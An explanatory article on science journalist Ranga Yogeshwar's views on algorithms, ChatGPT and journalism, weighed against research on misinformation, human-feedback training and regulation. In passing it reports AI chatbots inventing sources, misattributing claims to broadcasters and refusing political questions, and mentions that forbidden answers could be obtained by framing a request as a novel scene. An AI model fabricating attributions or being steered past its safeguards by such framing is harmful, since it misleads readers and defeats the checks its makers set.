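# Ranga Yogeshwar on ChatGPT and generative AI in German media

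## Yogeshwar's career, his earlier warnings about algorithms, and the television debates of 2023

Ranga Yogeshwar, born in Luxembourg in 1959, is a physicist and one of Germany's best-known science journalists. Since 2023 he has commented in interviews, in talks and on television on ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. He has also discussed generative AI in general, which is software that produces new text, images, sound or video from patterns learned from many examples. These comments build on a criticism of algorithms that he had developed by 2017, when few people outside research laboratories had heard of language models.

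### From particle physics to television

Yogeshwar's father was an Indian engineer and his mother a Luxembourgish artist, and he spent most of his early childhood in India. He studied physics at RWTH Aachen University, specialising in experimental particle physics and astrophysics. He then worked at the Swiss Institute for Nuclear Research, CERN in Geneva, and the Jülich research centre.

Yogeshwar moved into journalism in 1983. He first appeared on camera to explain technology in 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster, according to *We need to change* (Dohnke, 2018), an interview for the company magazine of the industrial supplier Schaeffler. A year later he joined Westdeutscher Rundfunk (WDR) in Cologne, a public broadcaster funded by a household fee and legally independent of the state. He presented its science magazine *Quarks & Co* from 1993 to 2018. He was also deputy head of WDR's television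 science group from 1995 and its head from 2001 to 2005, according to the London Speaker Bureau, a speakers' agency. Since 2008 he has worked as an independent journalist and author. His reporting on the Fukushima nuclear accident won the German Television Award in 2011, according to a Deutsche Telekom biography.

Yogeshwar comes to AI as a reporter trained in physics, and he has never built such systems for a living. In *Nächste Ausfahrt Zukunft* ("Next Exit: The Future"), Yogeshwar (2017) lists his first-hand encounters with new technology, including an AI laboratory in Sweden, a cloning laboratory in South Korea and a prototype self-driving car in Hanover.

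### How ChatGPT produces text

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. The program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, so an answer of three hundred words takes several hundred rounds.

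The probabilities come from training. Engineers run enormous amounts of text through the model, compare its prediction at each point with the token that actually follows, and adjust billions of internal numbers to raise the right token's score. They then adjust the model again using people's ratings of its answers. This second step, human feedback training, turns a program that continues texts into one that answers questions.

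The basic procedure does not check whether a sentence is true. If the training texts mention Yogeshwar often enough, the most probable word after "Ranga Yogeshwar was born in" will be "Luxembourg". If they rarely mention him, it may be "India", because that sort of word tends to follow an Indian name, and the sentence will be just as grammatical and sound just as sure. A false statement presented as fact in this way is usually called a hallucination. *Erklärbare KI* ("Explainable AI"; Wenke, 2026) gives two typical examples from Rolf Drechsler, a professor of computer science in Bremen: a recommendation for a book that does not exist and a reference to a scientific source that does not exist. Newer systems can search the web before they answer, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

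The model generates both the true birthplace and the false one from patterns in which words tend to follow others. Yogeshwar had objected for years to similar reliance on patterns in machines that had nothing to do with writing.

### Causes and correlations

The first chapter of Yogeshwar's 2017 book begins with his automatic coffee machine broken. As he makes coffee by hand with a paper filter, he notices that the machine had always hidden the grinding, heating and dosing from him. Its message to empty the coffee grounds had also appeared without warning, mostly when he was in a hurry, and he got no coffee until he obeyed. Yogeshwar plays the story for laughs, but he repeats its two complaints in his later remarks on AI, that people cannot see inside the devices they depend on and that it becomes unclear who is directing whom. A later chapter asks "who programs whom?", a question he also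 took on a lecture tour of Turkey. When pressed for a clear answer in the Goethe-Institut's *It affects us all*, he gave none, but wondered whether the interpreters at his lecture in Ankara would still have work in ten years, given how much in language depends on irony and tone.

In the book's introduction, Yogeshwar also warns that algorithms increasingly shape behaviour and could endanger democracy. One reason he gives is how quickly new technology now spreads. Berlin's Leipziger Straße got electric street lamps in 1882, yet thirty years later only 3.5 per cent of the city's homes were connected to the grid. The telephone took 75 years to reach 100 million users; Facebook took 4.4 years and the game Candy Crush Saga 1.3. (By a common estimate, ChatGPT needed about two months.) The comparison favours the newer products, since a telephone company had to lay cables and a game spreads over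 networks and handsets that people already own. Even so, he is right that societies no longer have a generation or so to adapt to an invention, as they once did.

Yogeshwar presents the philosophical core of his warnings in a chapter of *Nächste Ausfahrt Zukunft* titled "Das Ende der Kausalität" ("The End of Causality"). He sets the argument out most fully in Deutsche Telekom's *Video-interview with Ranga Yogeshwar*, an undated conversation about whether algorithms have prejudices. He starts from the Enlightenment, whose basic idea, he says, was cause and effect. Courts apply that idea when they ask who did a thing and why, and assign guilt accordingly. Learning systems instead search large amounts of data for features that tend to occur together, and these correlations are enough to produce a prediction.

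His example is Kreditech, a lender that judged creditworthiness from applicants' emails and social network data. Rejected applicants had no way to ask why. A software developer told Yogeshwar, "we don't know the reason, either."

From this he concludes that society has quietly replaced causality with correlation and reversed the order of events. The police, who used to come after a crime, can now act on the probability of one, and doctors can intervene against a disease that a patient does not have and may never get. He thinks that because nobody can argue with a correlation across countless data streams, people will end up accepting the output as fate, and modern technology will lead back to a medieval frame of mind.

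Dohnke reports that Yogeshwar regards the Enlightenment and the German constitution as his personal "operating system". In an interview for the Spanish newspaper *El País*, he told Carbajosa (2018) that causality is the basis of democracy and that no one should face arrest because of an algorithm's output. He cited COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate an offender's risk of committing another crime, and attributed its bias against black prisoners to biased data. He also described personnel managers who scored job applicants by their choice of words. He told Dohnke that even experts do not understand how neural networks really work, and that people lack "a kind of user manual for progress".

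A year later he applied the theme to medicine as keynote speaker at the German radiologists' congress of 2019. In *Die Daten sind das Programm*, an interview for the radiologists' society DRG, he asked what should happen when software detects a malignant tumour and an experienced doctor finds none, and who is responsible if the doctor overrules the software and is wrong. He expected that correlating many kinds of data would make it possible to diagnose breast cancer before a mammogram was taken.

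In DW's television film *The great leap forward*, from the same year (2019), Yogeshwar visits AI researchers in Europe, the United States and China. According to the programme notes, humans can no longer comprehend how algorithms reach their decisions. The notes also contain a warning about AI-made sound and video (deepfakes) that viewers will struggle to tell from the real thing.

Yogeshwar did not oppose technology itself. Hauck, who reviewed the 2017 book for a physics magazine, found it sceptical but not pessimistic. In 2018 Yogeshwar told Carbajosa that things would turn out well because people would be forced to ask fundamental questions. He wants "reflected progress", in which a society settles its goals first and then looks for the technology.

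### How far the argument carries

Yogeshwar was right that algorithms are opaque. Eight years later, in August 2026, Wenke still describes the decision paths of neural networks as barely traceable. Wenke also explains why engineers accept this. Early AI followed explicit rules that anyone could read, such as that a chair has four legs, a seat and a back, but it failed because the world is full of exceptions. Systems that learn from examples can handle the exceptions, but they don't have readable rules.

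But his argument treats opacity and correlation as one fault, when they are separate. A bank can score loan applicants with a ten-line table that assigns points for things like income and years in the same job. Every line is a correlation, yet applicants can see exactly how they were scored. Kreditech's developer could not give a reason because the model was too complicated to read, which is a different problem with partly different remedies. One remedy is to change a single entry in the application and run the model again to see whether the refusal becomes an approval. The applicant then learns what made the difference, even though nobody has examined the model's inner workings.

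The history is also too simple. David Hume, a central Enlightenment figure, argued that people never observe a cause, only one kind of event regularly following another. Life insurers were already setting premiums from tables of deaths in the eighteenth century. Vaccination, another achievement of that period, treats healthy people against a disease they may never catch. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked. People relied on many correlations and preventive measures before algorithms, and Yogeshwar would presumably want to keep most of them.

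COMPAS is a harder case than he allowed. The defendant's first obstacle is that the maker keeps the formula a trade secret, not that a network is unreadable. Better data would not necessarily end the unequal treatment either. Suppose that 50 out of 100 people in one group reoffend and 20 out of 100 in another, and that a score is equally reliable for both. It flags 60 per cent of those who reoffend, and 60 per cent of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, 20 of them wrongly, which is 40 per cent of those who would not reoffend. In the second it flags 20 people, 8 of them wrongly, or 10 per cent. The data in this example contain no errors, yet a person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group. Biased policing may well explain why the recorded rates differ, in which case his diagnosis is partly right. Even then,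 someone has to make the political choice of which kind of equality the score should meet.

The argument seems strongest where mistakes go undetected. If software wrongly reports a tumour, a biopsy will reveal the error, and over thousands of patients a hospital can learn how often to trust the program without understanding how it works. But a person whom a lender wrongly refuses never gets the chance to repay, so the error is never recorded. The same is true of a prisoner who is wrongly kept in prison because of a score. In such cases a stated reason may be the only thing the person can contest, so Yogeshwar seems right to insist on one.

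ChatGPT does not fit the scheme well. Kreditech gave no reasons, whereas ChatGPT gives long ones on request. But it produces the explanation by the same process of prediction as the answer, and the explanation need not describe how the model arrived at that answer. Users can therefore feel they have been told why when they have not. Yogeshwar did not foresee this in his warnings of 2017 and 2018, which concerned machines that judge people. On language he was guessing, like everyone else. He suggested to Carbajosa that humanity might be entering a post-textual age, in which people tell and hear stories instead of reading and writing. Four years later, a machine that writes was the most talked-about in the world. By the time of his long interview with DW Akademie, the training arm of the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, language had become his central concern.

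### The "Münchner Runde" with a robot guest

The confirmed broadcast from the first months of the ChatGPT debate is an edition of "Münchner Runde", a talk show on Bayerischer Rundfunk, Bavaria's public broadcaster. Two short notices document it. *Robots and artificial intelligence*, an announcement from MIRMI, the robotics institute of the Technical University of Munich, lists the guests. Yogeshwar appeared with Alena Buyx, who chaired the German Ethics Council, Judith Gerlach, the Bavarian minister for digital affairs, and Dagmar Schuller, an AI entrepreneur and vice-president of the regional chamber of commerce. Pepper, a humanoid robot running ChatGPT, was also at the table.

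The announcement gives neither a date nor the programme's name. The name comes from *KI becomes kind of a virtual sparring partner* (Priller-Gebhardt, 2023), an interview with Marie Kilg, a journalist and innovation manager at Deutsche Welle. Kilg mentions that on "Münchner Runde" a robot called Pepper used ChatGPT to join a discussion with the studio audience. The announcement and Kilg most likely refer to the same evening. The interview appeared on 26 April 2023, so the programme must have aired between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and that day.

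Neither notice includes anything Yogeshwar said on the programme, so his views on ChatGPT have to come from other sources. The guest list shows only that the programme's makers wanted him in the discussion, alongside an ethicist, a politician and a businesswoman.

His company that evening reflected a time when journalists and researchers were trying to keep up with a field that changed by the week. At the Science Media Center's March 2023 press briefing, *Sprachmodelle, Robotik, Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion*, the moderator began by noting that OpenAI had released GPT-4, a stronger model, the week before, and that Google had just opened its rival Bard to a limited number of people. Putting ChatGPT into a robot was an obvious way to get these developments onto television, but it blurred what was new. In such a setup, one program turns speech into text, the language model produces a reply, and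 another program reads the reply aloud. The head, arms and large eyes add nothing to the model's command of language, but they make it much easier for an audience to feel that somebody is there.

Five years earlier, during the *El País* interview, Yogeshwar had played Carbajosa a demonstration in which a machine telephones a hairdresser, passes for a human customer and books an appointment. He called it immoral and said that robots should have to introduce themselves as AI assistants. Pepper meets that demand because it looks like a robot, but a paragraph from ChatGPT in an email or newspaper article carries no visible sign that a machine wrote it.

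## Language, false information and the future of journalism: the DW Akademie interview

Yogeshwar gave his fullest account of generative AI and the press in an interview with Alexandra Spaeth of DW Akademie. The published text is undated, but it most likely appeared between July 2023, when Twitter became X, and July 2024, because it mentions "X (formerly Twitter)" and a copy had been saved by the later date. His remarks therefore concern GPT-4 and its rivals of that time. DW Akademie edited the conversation for brevity, which may explain some abrupt jumps.

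### Language as the basis of everything

Yogeshwar begins by saying that, for the first time in history, language is "no longer the big monopoly of humans". He argues that democracy, the economy and the law all rest on language, so a machine that can produce it affects all of them. He calls this "something like a hack of our civilized world". He says machines might create new narratives and even new religions, since religion is language too ("In the beginning was the word"), and these could destabilise existing structures. He thinks social networks have already polarised people and damaged democratic debate, and that AI could make both problems worse.

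The historian Yuval Noah Harari had published a very similar argument in *The Economist* in April 2023, including the points about hacking and religions. One step in it is weak, because words get their force from the authority that institutions give to people and offices. ChatGPT can write a flawless court judgment, but nobody goes to prison because of it, since no judge has signed it.

The machines do make text cheaper to produce. Someone who wanted five hundred versions of a false story, each in a different voice, once had to pay writers for weeks, and can now have them for almost nothing. But the stories only do harm if people read them and pass them on, and Yogeshwar relies on a figure for that point.

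### "Six times faster"

Yogeshwar says fake news spreads six times faster than correct information, citing an analysis by Sinan Aral of MIT. He attributes this to people's interest in the extraordinary combined with the algorithms of the attention economy, the business model in which platforms earn advertising money by holding users' attention.

The figure comes from *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018). The researchers collected about 126,000 chains of retweets from 2006 to 2017, involving some three million people, and used the verdicts of six fact-checking organisations to classify stories as true or false. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False stories were also 70 per cent more likely to be retweeted, even after the researchers accounted for the original poster's activity and follower count. Automated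 accounts sped up the spread of true and false stories about equally. False stories were more novel to the people who shared them, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust.

The number is right, but it covers less than Yogeshwar suggests. The "truth" in this comparison consists of rumours that someone thought worth checking and that turned out to be correct. Vosoughi and colleagues also had students verify a second set of rumours that no fact-checker had examined, with nearly the same result, but those were still rumours rather than ordinary news reports.

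Tokita, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform*, started instead with the most popular articles of the day. Professional fact-checkers rated 139 articles from the winter of 2019–20, finding 102 true and 37 false or misleading. The true articles had a potential audience of 492 million on Twitter and the false ones 16.5 million, or roughly 4.8 million per true article and 450,000 per false one. These are upper limits, because the researchers counted every follower of everyone who shared an article. Still, a false rumour can spread faster than a true one and reach far fewer people than the main news.

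Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, re-examined the claim that false stories also travel through longer and more branching chains. When they compared only chains of equal size, the differences disappeared. If a true and a false story had each reached 100 people, the shapes of their chains did not show which was false. People were still more likely to pass a false story on.

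That alone can have large effects. If each share leads on average to 0.5 further shares, a story gets 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, or 2 shares in all. If the average rises by 70 per cent, to 0.85, the total is about 6.7. In Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021), Ugander concluded that demoting big accounts or flagging long chains would slow true and false news alike, so it makes more sense to get people to think about accuracy before they share.

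Neither analysis supports blaming ranking algorithms, because both use data on what people retweeted, not on what appeared in their feeds. Also, according to *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, Twitter only introduced algorithmic curation of the timeline in 2016, so there was little ranking for most of the period.

Better evidence came later. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed and found that the ranking amplified emotional posts hostile to the other political side. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt the ranking program that Twitter published in 2023. For each post, the program estimates how likely a user is to reply, retweet or like, multiplies these probabilities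 by 13.5, 1 and 0.5 (among other signals), and adds the results. A post with no chance of a reply, a 15 per cent chance of a retweet and a 30 per cent chance of a like scores 0.30, so it ranks above a post with only a 2 per cent chance of a reply, which scores 0.27.

Posts that link to unreliable sites depend more on such quick reactions. Replies made up 33 per cent of the response to them, against 46 per cent for posts linking to reliable sites with the same total response. In Li and Gao's simulation, changing the weights did little or made things worse, but holding back a post until the program predicted that it would draw replies or comments reduced the advantage of unreliable sites. The simulation was not a measurement on the live platform, but together with the audit it makes Yogeshwar's suspicion of the algorithms look reasonable, even though he cites the wrong study for it.

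### Can readers recognise machine text?

Yogeshwar says the hope that AI could identify machine-written text has failed, and that "in a historical sense, the Turing test works". In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a human and a machine and has to say which is which.

He was about right for short chats at the time he spoke. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of personalities, summarises an experiment in which judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for real humans. But the judges talked to only one partner at a time, which makes it easier for a machine to pass as human.

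In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the harder version of the test, in which judges talked to a person and a machine side by side. Their 284 participants played 1,023 games of up to five minutes. When the researchers instructed GPT-4.5 to act like an introverted young person who knows internet slang, judges picked it as the human in 73 per cent of games, more often than they picked the actual human. Without that role, they picked it in 36 per cent. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23 per cent, which is a useful check that they were not just guessing.

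In 61 per cent of the games the judges made small talk, which suits a language model. The most successful judges said something bizarre to see how the other side would react, or tried to override the model's instructions, but a newspaper reader can't do either with an article.

Yogeshwar's verdict on finished texts holds up less well. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023 because it was too inaccurate; in the company's tests it had caught only 26 per cent of machine-written texts. He probably had this sort of failure in mind. In 2025, however, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer gave 300 articles to five people who often use ChatGPT for writing, and their majority vote was wrong about one article. So practised readers can learn to spot machine text even if most people can't, and a newsroom could employ some of them. Yogeshwar's qualified claim that we cannot tell the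 difference "at least at first sight" is more accurate than the flat statement before it.

None of these tests checks whether a text is true, which is the reader's main problem. Even a perfect detector would not solve it, because people can write lies and machine-written text, such as a weather report, can be accurate.

### AI that feeds on AI

Yogeshwar adds that AI is "self-referencing". The internet is filling up with machine-made content, and he expects this to make it very difficult to tell false information from correct.

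Researchers call one version of this loop "model collapse". A model trained on a collection of texts reproduces common things reliably but rare things only sometimes. Suppose 3 texts in 1,000 mention an obscure fact, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly writes 1,000 new texts. There is about a 5 per cent chance that none of them mentions the fact. If none does, a second model trained only on the new texts could not recover it. Over many generations, more of the rare material disappears. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Nature* in 2024 by training successive versions of a small language model, each on its predecessor's output, until the model produced nonsense.

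The main reply is that nobody throws the old texts away. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared two set-ups. In one, each generation of synthetic data replaces the last, and in the other it joins the existing human data. They calculated the error exactly for a simple statistical model. With replacement, it grows in proportion to the number of generations, so the tenth model has ten times the error of the first. With accumulation, it never exceeds about 1.65 times the first model's error. The real internet resembles the second case more than the first, though the human share of new text may well shrink.

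This research is about models getting worse, but Yogeshwar is worried about readers. A shorter loop matters more for them, in which a chatbot searches the web, finds a false story and repeats it. The magazine Prospect reported that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found falsehoods in 35 per cent of chatbots' answers to questions about the news, about double the rate of a year before. One reason was that the chatbots no longer declined any questions, after refusing 31 per cent in the earlier test.

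Chatbots did better in a more recent test. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026), a report for the American public radio network NPR, says that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did so more reliably than search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Thirty questions about foreign propaganda don't cancel out the earlier result, but they are evidence against the idea that the line between true and false must keep blurring as AI spreads.

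### Will credibility sell?

Yogeshwar sees an opportunity for journalism. He predicts that credibility will be the "main unique selling point" within a couple of years, and that this could save the profession if it stops competing for attention.

*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of something close to this, run with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, Germany's largest non-tabloid daily. In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers took a short picture quiz. Half of them, chosen at random, had to say which images AI had made. The others saw only real photographs and had to say where each one came from. Readers who took the AI quiz got 28 per cent of the answers right, while guessing among the four options would have given them 25 per cent. Yogeshwar's pessimism about detection therefore seems justified for pictures, at least for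 a set this hard.

The AI quiz made readers more worried about disinformation and slightly lowered their trust in every outlet the researchers asked about. Trust in the Süddeutsche itself fell by only 0.02 points, on a scale where it scored 2.9 out of 3. Yet these readers' visits to the paper rose by 2.5 per cent over the next three days, an effect that faded within about two weeks. Five months later, roughly 29 in 1,000 had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with 41 in 1,000 in the other group. Campante and colleagues value the retained subscriptions at €456,000 a year. They attribute the result to the paper's relative value, since readers who trust it a little less still trust it more than the alternatives.

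This partly supports Yogeshwar. About 94 per cent of the participants already subscribed, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether credibility attracts new customers. The amount readers said they would pay did not change. In a follow-up survey in February 2026, with a different sample of participants, the effects on worry and trust had disappeared. One of the researchers also works for the newspaper.

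Suspicion can also hurt honest outlets. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a real agency photograph or an AI image. Many thought the real photograph was AI-generated. Interest in the outlet's newsletter was about 10 percentage points lower among those who believed the image came from AI, even when it was real.

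Credibility can also only sell journalism if readers know who did the reporting, and AI assistants make that harder. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. EBU and BBC found a significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Bad sourcing was the most common, at 31 per cent, and included false claims attributed to broadcasters that had never made them. Gemini had serious sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, while the others stayed below 25 per cent. The assistants were improving. ASIS International notes that the share of answers with significant problems had dropped from 51 to 37 per cent on comparable BBC tests. Newer models have since replaced those tested.

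But more accurate answers would solve only half of the problem, because an assistant that gets everything right gives the reader even less reason to visit the newspaper. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that 10 per cent of respondents in the Reuters Institute's latest yearly survey use chatbots for news, and that trust in news is at 37 per cent, the lowest since 2015. So far there is no sign that a flood of doubtful content has raised the standing of journalism as a whole.

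### What is left for journalists

Yogeshwar considers AI useful in newsrooms for research, for combining data from different sources and above all for programming, as long as journalists still check every fact three times. He sees its limits in work such as analysing a conflict, where a good journalist finds new connections and aspects. He says this is very difficult for AI, "at least right now".

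He was wise to add those words, but the gap had not closed by the summer of 2026. Jordaan (2026) reports in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* that chatbots can get the facts right and still fail on context and judgement, even lending conspiracy theories some legitimacy. DW Akademie's own trainers take a similar view in *AI and journalism*, agreeing that AI can support journalistic thinking but not replace it.

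Yogeshwar told DW Akademie that advertising had moved elsewhere and that journalism no longer had an economic basis. A study presented in Munich on 22 October 2026, *Der deutsche Medienmarkt 2035*, supports his pessimism. It contains four scenarios, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Vier Szenarien zur Zukunft der Medien* (2026). K-News' *Число журналистов в Германии может сократиться вдвое к 2035 году* (2026) reports that Germany had about 40,000 professional journalists in 2023 and that this number could fall by 12 to 50 per cent by 2035, to between about 35,000 and 20,000. The number falls in all four scenarios, though the worst, "Big Tech Takeover", made the headlines.

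These are scenarios, not forecasts. The public broadcasters ARD, ZDF and Deutschlandradio commissioned the study, and they have an obvious interest in results that show commercial media in trouble.

### Paying for a fire brigade

Yogeshwar argues that society should support journalism with public money, just as the citizens of every town agree to pay for a fire brigade even if there was no fire last year. He points to German public broadcasting, which was founded after the Second World War in response to Nazi propaganda, and wants to adapt it to the new media world.

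This is hard to reconcile with his prediction about credibility. If readers will pay for credible news, it doesn't need public funding like a fire brigade. The Süddeutsche experiment supports the case for public funding, because worried readers were more loyal but would not pay more. Public funding also makes economic sense. When a reporter exposes a corrupt mayor, everyone in town benefits, including people who never bought the paper, so too few will pay voluntarily.

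The comparison with a fire brigade fails because journalists need to be independent of whoever funds them. People disagree bitterly about what counts as good journalism, but not about whether a house is on fire. Yogeshwar also wants journalists to be society's devil's advocate, so they may have to investigate the government that funds them, which a fire brigade never has to do. Germany's household fee is meant to protect broadcasters' independence by keeping them out of the government budget, but the parliaments of the sixteen states still have to approve the amount.

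The fee also does not reach the outlets in most danger. Private media will suffer most in the coming years, according to mobiFlip's *Deutscher Medienmarkt vor drastischem Umbruch* (2026), and newspapers get nothing from the fee. Yogeshwar, who spent more than twenty years at a public broadcaster, asks for "much stronger support for journalism" but does not say which newsrooms should get the money or who would choose them.

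## Value filters, regulation and education: his case up to 2026

Yogeshwar also told DW Akademie that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were trying to include a "value filter" to keep their systems from supporting "bad things". He gave the example of someone who asks an AI how to rob a bank and gets "quite a cool answer" that could help a robber. He said people in countries such as Kenya or Bangladesh do most of the work for the filter, evaluating an AI's statements so that the companies can filter out the bad ones.

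He presents this as the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system act as its makers or users intend. In his example, the user is a robber who wants the plan and the maker, OpenAI, wants to withhold it, so someone has to decide whose wishes count.

### Raters in Bangladesh, labellers in Kenya

Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described training a model with human feedback in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Contractors first wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model learned to imitate them. The model then produced several answers to the same request, and contractors ranked them.

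People cannot rank millions of answers, so the engineers trained a second model to predict the rankings by giving each answer a score. If one answer scores d points more than another, the predicted chance that a rater prefers it is 1/(1 + e^−d). Suppose a refusal to help the bank robber scores 2 and a detailed plan scores −1. The difference is 3, so the predicted share of raters who prefer the refusal is about 95 per cent. Finally, the engineers adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. They also penalise it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, because a model trained on the score alone tends to produce strange texts that score well but read badly.

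All of this makes refusals more likely, but it includes no filter that stops a finished text before it reaches the user. So people could sometimes still get a forbidden answer by presenting the request as, for example, a scene from a novel.

Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in January 2023 that OpenAI had sent tens of thousands of passages to the outsourcing company Sama, whose workers in Kenya read descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture and labelled them by type. They took home roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour. OpenAI used the labels to train a separate program that recognises such text and can block it or remove it from training data. This program is a filter in the ordinary sense, but many of the passages seem to have come from the internet, not from an AI.

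So Yogeshwar treats two different jobs as one. He is right that both depended on contract workers far from Silicon Valley, and Bangladesh is a good example. Of the contractors on Ouyang's project who answered a small voluntary survey, 22 per cent were Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American.

### Whose values?

Yogeshwar adds that values differ between cultures and periods. A Chinese AI might therefore allow or forbid different things than a European or American one, and technology would come to reflect "the underlying cultures".

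The first half of this is well supported. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's model refused about a third of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused fewer than 3 per cent. The Chinese models' answers tended to be shorter and less accurate. Maarten Buyl and colleagues (2024) had models describe several thousand political figures and measured how favourable the descriptions were. Chinese and Western models gave different results for people involved in geopolitical conflicts. But the same model's descriptions were also more or less favourable depending on whether they were in Chinese or English, and Western models differed among themselves on subjects such as inclusion and inequality, so "an American AI" is a less uniform category than Yogeshwar suggests.

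"Culture" is a doubtful explanation, though. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". If a chatbot refuses to discuss the Tiananmen massacre, that is evidence about the Chinese government but hardly evidence of what Chinese people value.

The raters' own culture doesn't explain much about ChatGPT's values either. If it did, ChatGPT's answers should partly reflect the values of raters in Dhaka and Manila. Yan Tao and colleagues (2024) put ten questions from international values surveys to five OpenAI models, and the answers came closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. This is likely because most of the training text is in English and OpenAI writes the instructions the raters follow. Yogeshwar is right to ask about values, but the question should go to the people who write those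 instructions.

In the later NIM Insights interview *We Will Start to Organize our Everyday Lives More Effectively Using AI* (2024), he said that AI is "in principle" a neutral system that becomes dangerous in the wrong hands. That is hard to reconcile with what he had told DW Akademie. His earlier view seems better, because a model trained to prefer some answers over others has a slant before anyone misuses it.

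### Profit and the rich minority

Yogeshwar also criticises the industry's motives. He told DW Akademie that technology companies have always talked of fighting hunger, injustice and climate change, and that none of these promises came true. He sees AI as driven by business models, investment and profit, and as one more tool for strengthening capitalist structures. He said innovation had always centred on "a rich white minority" producing for another such minority, and he wants to give it a new purpose.

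"Always" is too strong, because a company's profit motive doesn't determine who benefits. In 2007, the Kenyan telephone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa, a service that lets people send money by text message from a simple mobile phone. Safaricom makes money from it, and Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that it had lifted about 194,000 Kenyan households out of extreme poverty.

Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave a random half of 640 small business owners in Kenya a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp. On average it made no difference to their results, but owners whose businesses had been doing well gained from it, while those who had been struggling did worse. The tool widened the gap between them, which is closer to Yogeshwar's suspicion than to the industry's promises.

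He also told DW Akademie that technology "is not going to solve our future issues". Speaking to NIM Insights, he praised an antibiotic against resistant germs that researchers had developed with AI, and systems that could coordinate a household's solar panels, heat pump and car charger to save energy. Those systems would mostly help people who own a house with solar panels, whereas resistant infections do the most damage in poor countries. His case would be stronger if he said that technology alone won't determine who gets the antibiotic.

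### "Let's ground Facebook"

Yogeshwar calls for new laws partly because, he says, fake news attracts attention and so earns platforms money. He argues that politicians have become too afraid of the technology companies to regulate them, and that the industry immediately calls any attempt censorship. He concludes that democracy needs "reflected politics and finally clear legislation" to survive.

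Platforms can earn money from dishonest advertisers. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta, Facebook's owner, had internally projected that about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad. Scam advertisements differ from political fake news, but the report weakens an argument a platform could make, that it has every reason to remove lies because advertisers hate to appear beside them.

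In a post on his Facebook page, Yogeshwar demanded, "Let's ground Facebook". He explained the demand to DW Akademie by pointing to Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users and worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. He said the affair had shown Facebook's impact on democratic elections.

It showed how carelessly Facebook handled personal data, but not that the consultancy changed many votes. Britain's data protection authority examined the firm's computers and concluded in 2020 that it had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology.

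Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) tested something close to a grounding on individual users. They paid thousands of Facebook and Instagram users to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the 2020 American election, and compared them with users who stayed off for only one week. Political polarisation hardly changed, and the researchers found no clear effect on how people voted. Meta employees worked on the study, and it cannot rule out effects on society as a whole, because people who leave Facebook still have friends, politicians and newspapers around them that use it. Yogeshwar may be right about those effects, but Cambridge Analytica is poor evidence for them.

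The complaint about censorship also deserves a better answer than he gives. He wants platforms to be told that "certain things are not acceptable" but never says which things. Germany's 2017 Network Enforcement Act shows the difficulty, because it threatened platforms with heavy fines for leaving illegal posts online but none for deleting lawful ones. Cautious companies therefore had good reason to delete too much.

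### Has anyone pressed the button?

Yogeshwar was wrong to say "nobody dares", because the EU had already passed the Digital Services Act in 2022. Since August 2023, the act has required platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections and public debate. They must also offer a feed not based on profiling. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Users can demand reasons for a deletion and appeal against it, which partly answers the censorship objection. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, followed in June 2024.

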